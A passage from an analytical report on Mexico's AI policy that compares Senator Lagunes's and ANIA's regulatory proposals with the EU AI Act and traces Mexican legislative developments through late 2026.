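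Money and computing power are the main obstacles. Mexico spent 0.28% of its GDP on research and development in 2021, half the average for Latin America and the Caribbean. Federal spending on information technology fell by 23.7% in real terms between 2018 and 2022. The country had one supercomputer, according to a 2023 index, and no policy for building more. Venture capital for AI was 266 million dollars in 2022. Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues put the cost of developing GPT-4, a 2023 model, at over 100 million dollars, and the cost of a single OpenAI data centre at 60 billion.

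Since Lagunes spoke, plans have changed more visibly than these conditions. A proposal by the technology alliance AIT México, published in Vocero, refers to a National Artificial Intelligence Laboratory announced under President Sheinbaum. The 2025 plan promises a government cloud that would store public data and offer services to states and municipalities. But in March 2026, Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues still described Latin America as short of basic infrastructure and of access to chips and servers, and said Mexico's digital policies lacked continuity.

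Some of Lagunes's aims are much more realistic than others. Mexican firms can build a hospital tool on someone else's model, as many large companies that lack their own already do. Such a firm would be a developer, but a foreign supplier would still control what it pays for the model and whether it has access. Her aim for chips is harder to judge because she did not say whether she meant designing, manufacturing or packaging them. These activities differ enormously in cost and in how much independence they bring.

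She also predicted that Latin America would become the fourth AI bloc, after the United States, China and the European Union. At the time, at least eight countries in the region had introduced AI legislation, so a bloc with coordinated rules was conceivable. Little evidence supports the prediction that the region will become a bloc in AI production, and it is not yet much of a regulatory bloc either, since Mexico, one of its largest economies, has no AI strategy.

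### Sovereignty as a matter of rights

Other Mexican experts do speak of sovereignty. The working paper *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés et al., 2024) proposes a "sovereign" policy founded on human rights, substantive equality, social justice, environmental protection and democratic values. It was published on 10 August 2024, seven months after the interview, and was addressed above all to the incoming president. Some of its nine authors had represented Mexico in the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, and others belonged to a feminist AI research network.

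They use "sovereign" to mean that the country starts from the needs and rights of its own diverse population when it decides what AI is for. They argue that countries in the Global South supply the AI industry with natural resources, data, cheap labour and customers but have little say in how the world governs it. Mexico should therefore decide which part of the production chain it wants to occupy, from collecting data to designing algorithms and developing the final product.

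Lagunes's phrase "from consumers to developers" leaves out most of that chain. A Mexican who labels images for a foreign company at low wages is already helping to develop AI, and more jobs of this kind would hardly be progress. Ricaurte and colleagues ask for labour rights for such workers and support for technology cooperatives. They also want limits on AI in policing and the military, whereas Lagunes mentioned public safety as an opportunity for Mexican engineers. They could consider a facial-recognition system built in Guadalajara a failure even if it advanced her industrial aim.

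The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Lagunes has her own list of human rights, and Ricaurte and colleagues want public investment in computing capacity, data centres and software. The two sides disagree mainly about who should decide. ANIA brought together companies, universities and public bodies, while Ricaurte and colleagues insist on a real role for the groups most likely to be harmed, including indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and platform workers, whom they say earlier initiatives left out. Wide participation is slow and won't fund a data centre, but it would help the state decide what to build with one.

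### What the National Development Plan contains

Lagunes told Context that ANIA's policy paper would go to whoever won the 2024 election and become part of the plan, which would lay the groundwork for regulation, a budget and education policies. At the December 2023 session, she had made a broader request for innovation, education and research, according to Vocero.

The broader request fared better in the plan that Gobierno de México published on 15 April 2025, which makes public innovation one of its three cross-cutting themes. The plan aims to turn Mexico into a "sovereign" scientific and technological power, train researchers with gender parity and reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. It also promises internet access for everyone living in poverty and guaranteed service in public places. Much of this matches what Lagunes had wanted, but these were also President Sheinbaum's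 campaign themes, so the resemblance is not evidence that ANIA influenced the plan.

AI gets much less attention. The diagnosis for the innovation theme mentions it as an example of an analytical tool that trained officials could use to improve services and policies. The strategies for technology, education and telecommunications don't mention it, and they contain neither the regulatory groundwork nor the dedicated AI budget she had expected.

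## Her case for regulation, set beside the EU AI Act

Lagunes wanted Mexico to regulate AI, but her remarks on when and how, made between October 2023 and January 2024, seem at first to conflict. According to a bulletin from the Cámara de Diputados (2023), she told a forum in the lower house in October that several things had to come before regulation: universal connectivity, digital and financial inclusion, education, digital skills and trust, and the rule of law. The bulletin paraphrases her, so the strict "before" may be the press office's word.

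Taken literally, this would postpone any AI law indefinitely. About a fifth of people were offline in 2022, and no country ever finishes building the rule of law. It is also odd to require digital trust in advance, since people usually trust a technology partly because rules protect them. A weaker version makes more sense. The state has to work on access and enforcement as well as the text of a law, because a right to challenge an automated decision is of little use to someone who can't get online or reach a court.

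In December she named a constitutional change as the one urgent step. According to Vocero, she said that nearly all of the 16 other AI bills changed the penal code or created offences, and suggested putting the experts' proposals into existing Mexican laws. Her complaint about the bills was a good one, because criminal law acts after the harm and usually requires intent. It does little about a recruitment program that marks women down without anybody intending it. Her own neurorights bill, seven months later, also added offences to the penal code, but it combined them with audits and other preventive duties.

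In January 2024, Lagunes warned that regulation based on fear could halt innovation. She did not name a law or proposal that she considered fear-based.

The three positions are compatible if the constitutional reform comes first. It would give Congress the power to legislate without imposing any duties on developers, so Congress could pass it while the government extended internet access and lawmakers worked out a measured statute. However, this order is inferred, and some evidence counts against it. In November 2023 she called for urgent attention to high-risk uses, which would have stayed largely unregulated in the meantime. Her neurorights bill would also have imposed heavy duties on companies long before Mexico met her October conditions.

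### The Article 73 reform

Mexico's constitution leaves the states any power it does not expressly give to the federation. Article 73 lists the subjects the federal Congress may legislate on, and it does not name AI. The 2023 initiative would have added AI, cybersecurity and neurorights.

Lagunes was one of several senators behind the initiative. MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023) names four sponsors from different groups, including Eduardo Ramírez of Morena, the governing party, and Xóchitl Gálvez of the PAN. Lagunes is not among the four, but the article gives them only as examples. The initiative's reasoning cites American research on AI and jobs, as her May 2023 resolution did.

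A column from the magazine Proceso, reprinted as Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026), argues that the reform was unnecessary because section XVII of Article 73 has let Congress legislate on information and communication technologies since 2013. Nobody had generative AI in mind then, but the Supreme Court accepts that constitutional terms can extend to new realities. For example, the power to regulate commerce now covers online shopping, which nobody foresaw in 1917.

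The column also distinguishes federal laws from general laws. A federal law governs a subject that belongs to the federation alone. A general law divides authority over a subject that the constitution already assigns jointly to the federation, the states and sometimes the municipalities, but it cannot create that shared authority. On this view AI belongs to the federation, so Congress should pass a federal law and can do so now.

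This is a strong objection to calling the reform urgent. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in both chambers and the approval of most state legislatures, which is a lot of effort to confirm a power that Congress probably has. The case for the reform is stronger if Congress wants a general law, because the constitution would then have to make the subject one that the federal and state governments share. An explicit power would also give companies less room to challenge a law in court. The 2013 wording is a less obvious basis for neurorights, which concern implants as well as information.

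San Luis Potosí has since tried to legislate on AI while the question remains open. In June 2026 the lawyer Jorge Chessal warned that the state's congress had no power to legislate sanctions on AI, according to Pulso's *Congreso debe tener cautela con ley contra la IA* (2026). The Proceso column instead holds that states may punish crimes committed with AI but may not regulate the technology. By mid-July the state's law had failed, and its sponsor, Héctor Serrano, was defending it as a forerunner of the national debate, Pulso reported in *"El tiempo nos dará la razón", dice Serrano tras fallida ley* (2026).

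### What ANIA proposed

The fullest proposal on how to regulate AI came from the alliance, not from Lagunes alone. It is in the 2024–2030 Agenda, which the OECD describes as a joint effort that ANIA coordinated with UNESCO. The Agenda has four main ideas on regulation. Rules should depend on risk, so a program that sorts holiday photos would face fewer rules than one that screens patients. They should be technologically neutral, applying to what a system does and not to a particular technique. They should also be flexible enough to change as AI does, and companies should partly regulate themselves.

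Self-regulation is the weakest of the four. It can work for technical standards, which engineers understand better than legislators do, but not for harms that customers can't see.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is also based on risk, but it is binding. It covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

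Most of the act's duties apply to high-risk uses, the tier below the banned ones. Some are AI components of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Others appear on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing, border control and systems meant to influence how people vote. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. The organisation that uses it must assign trained people to oversee it. The act requires almost nothing for systems with little risk, although people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled.

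The act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their makers must document the model, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes loss of human control among the risks it covers.

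Each member state must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher in each case. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Only part of this applies in late 2026. The bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mexico therefore cannot yet learn from how the core of the act works in practice.

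### Where they agree and differ

Lagunes said very little about Europe. In January 2024 she told Context that the EU was one of three main blocs working on AI, but she gave no opinion on its AI Act, which was not yet final. The comparison below is this report's own.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Lagunes or ANIA |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Duties rise with risk | ANIA: rules based on risk |
| High-risk subjects | Listed uses, including hiring and elections | Lagunes: work, election campaigns, the environment |
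| Human oversight | Overseers must be able to override or stop a high-risk system | Lagunes: human supervision, undefined |
| Transparency | Technical records, instructions for users, labels on deepfakes | Lagunes: algorithmic transparency |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties for their makers | ANIA: technological neutrality |
| Testing | At least one sandbox in each member state | ANIA's working groups: a supervised sandbox |
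| Self-regulation | Voluntary codes beside binding duties | ANIA: part of the regulatory scheme |
| Penalties | Fines linked to turnover | Lagunes: fines and prison terms only in the neurorights bill |
| Access and education | Largely outside the act | Lagunes: conditions for regulating |

Lagunes and the act agree most on method and on which subjects need attention. The environment is an exception, since Lagunes ranked it with elections, while the act gives it a minor place in documentation and voluntary codes. They disagree most clearly about powerful models. A strictly neutral law would regulate a hospital's use of a chatbot but not the company that trained the model. David Morales of UNAM made a similar case at the October 2023 forum for legislating on the use of AI and not its development. This would spare Mexican developers some paperwork. But a hospital can't test a model for hidden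 dangers as well as its developer can, and it is late to start testing once thousands of organisations are using the model.

Lagunes wanted a "Mexican regulatory model" that did not exclude the experience of other countries. There are good reasons not to copy the European act. It depends on well-staffed authorities in every member state, while Mexico has abolished two of the bodies that might have enforced a similar law. Foreign developers could also delay releasing a product in Mexico, which has less power over them than the EU does. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada bars it from demanding source code or algorithms as a condition of selling software, although regulators may ask for them in a specific investigation. A Mexican law on algorithmic transparency would need to respect this, probably by requiring test results and explanations instead.

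But a separate model with its own definitions would make some companies do much of their compliance work twice. A Mexican company that wants to sell a medical tool in Spain, for example, must meet the European rules anyway. It would be cheaper to borrow the EU's categories and definitions where they fit and keep local rules for local issues, such as indigenous languages. Lagunes's phrase allows for this, but she did not say which parts of foreign laws she would take.

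### Does regulation slow innovation?

Supporters of early binding rules argue that the harm is already happening and that companies build their products around whatever the law allows. If banks automate loans for ten years without keeping records, a later duty to explain refusals becomes expensive to meet. Clear rules can also help honest companies, since a hospital is more likely to buy a tool if it knows who is liable when the tool fails. At the October forum, the lawyer Kiyoshi Tsuru urged deputies to act at once because the sector was growing so fast, but he also asked them to study foreign bills thoroughly.

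The EU act itself is a good example for those who would wait to regulate AI. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Rules written for one generation of AI can burden the next without making it safer. Paperwork is also harder for a company of ten people to handle than for Google, so a badly designed law could protect the firms that Lagunes hoped Mexicans would compete with.

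Research on other kinds of regulation supports part of her warning. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the EU's data-protection law drove out about a third of the available apps and that half as many new ones entered. Many of the apps that left may have had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell at launch which ones will prove valuable.

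*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, finds a smaller effect. In France, many labour rules take effect when a company reaches 50 employees, and companies just below that size innovate less, apparently to avoid growing past it. The paper estimates that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%.

The way a government regulates can also help companies. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) studied financial start-ups in the British regulator's sandbox. They raised about 15% more capital after entering. The regulator chose the firms, so their quality may explain part of the difference, but the study also compared early entrants with firms admitted later.

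None of this research is about an AI law, and it measures what rules cost companies better than it measures the harm they prevent. The costs still look real, and they seem to depend heavily on how many small firms a rule covers. That supports exempting low-risk systems and opening a sandbox, as ANIA suggested, much more than it supports having no law. Mexico has gone without an AI law for years and still has few developers of the kind Lagunes wanted, mainly because they lack money and computing power. In a December 2025 bill, Guerra (2025), a senator from Lagunes's party, argues that the lack of regulation could limit AI's benefits as well as increase its risks.

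### What Mexico has done since

The Senate that took office in September 2024 has a special commission on AI, led by Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI. According to Vocero, the commission's plan for its second year was to settle the constitutional basis and then move to a general law. Zapata describes that law in *From Data to Principles* (Garduño, 2025) as one that would divide powers among the federal government, the states and the municipalities. A constitutional reform makes most sense for this kind of law, and Lagunes recommended the same order in 2023. Vocero reported that Zapata also wanted a separate national strategy, much as Lagunes had wanted both a strategy and a law.

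Individual senators proposed bills without waiting for the commission. After Guerra's bill, Karina Ruiz of Morena proposed a national AI law in February 2026. Like Lagunes, Ruiz (2026) makes ethics and human rights central to guiding regulation. She is more direct than Lagunes about loss of control, which she links to a shift from technology that people manage to AI that is technologically independent.

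In spring 2026 the Senate presented a much more detailed proposal after ten months of consultations. According to El Cronista, it has three levels of infringement, with penalties ranging from a public reprimand to the permanent closure of a service. The most serious level covers manipulating elections with AI, operating autonomous systems capable of serious harm, and developing tools designed mainly for fraud. The proposal also prohibits practices that cause serious harm to women or girls, including when the harm is a foreseeable result of the design. A new national authority would issue certificates and impose sanctions, and an observatory would look for bias against women and vulnerable groups.

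Much of this matches Lagunes's priorities. The proposal includes neurorights, tax incentives for innovation, help for small companies, and school lessons on human rights and digital governance. It is stricter than her public statements on AI in general, since she never set out a scale of penalties or called for powers to close a service. None of these reports credits her or ANIA with any part of the proposal. Elections, bias and deepfakes were also common concerns by 2026, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

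Almost three years after Lagunes called the constitutional reform urgent, the governing party, Morena, was still proposing it. In August, Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of the party's group in the lower house, filed an initiative to add AI to section XVII of Article 73, a section that is already sufficient, according to the Proceso column. La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) says she aims to provide legal certainty and protect rights without holding back innovation. A general law would follow, after consultation with the state legislatures.

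Political support grew in the second half of the year, but no law followed. In July, Ricardo Monreal, Morena's leader in the lower house, called regulation a priority for the next session (Vázquez, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*). President Sheinbaum was more cautious. On 24 September she rejected a ban and asked for a debate among academics, experts and citizens on what to regulate, but had no date for starting (Uribe, 2026, *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*).

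The commission was still working on its text on 21 October, when Zapata opened a discussion named after Claude, the AI system made by Anthropic. Hoy Tamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026) reports that Claude's representative in Mexico, Ricardo Lira de la Vega, said American or Japanese rules would not necessarily suit Mexican needs. Lagunes had made a similar argument for a Mexican model. The argument also suits a supplier, which may prefer a lighter local law to a strict foreign one.

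By 24 November, the Mexican Academy of Communication had made 58 proposals on the Senate bill, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026). It had also joined a discussion of another bill, which deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were still preparing.
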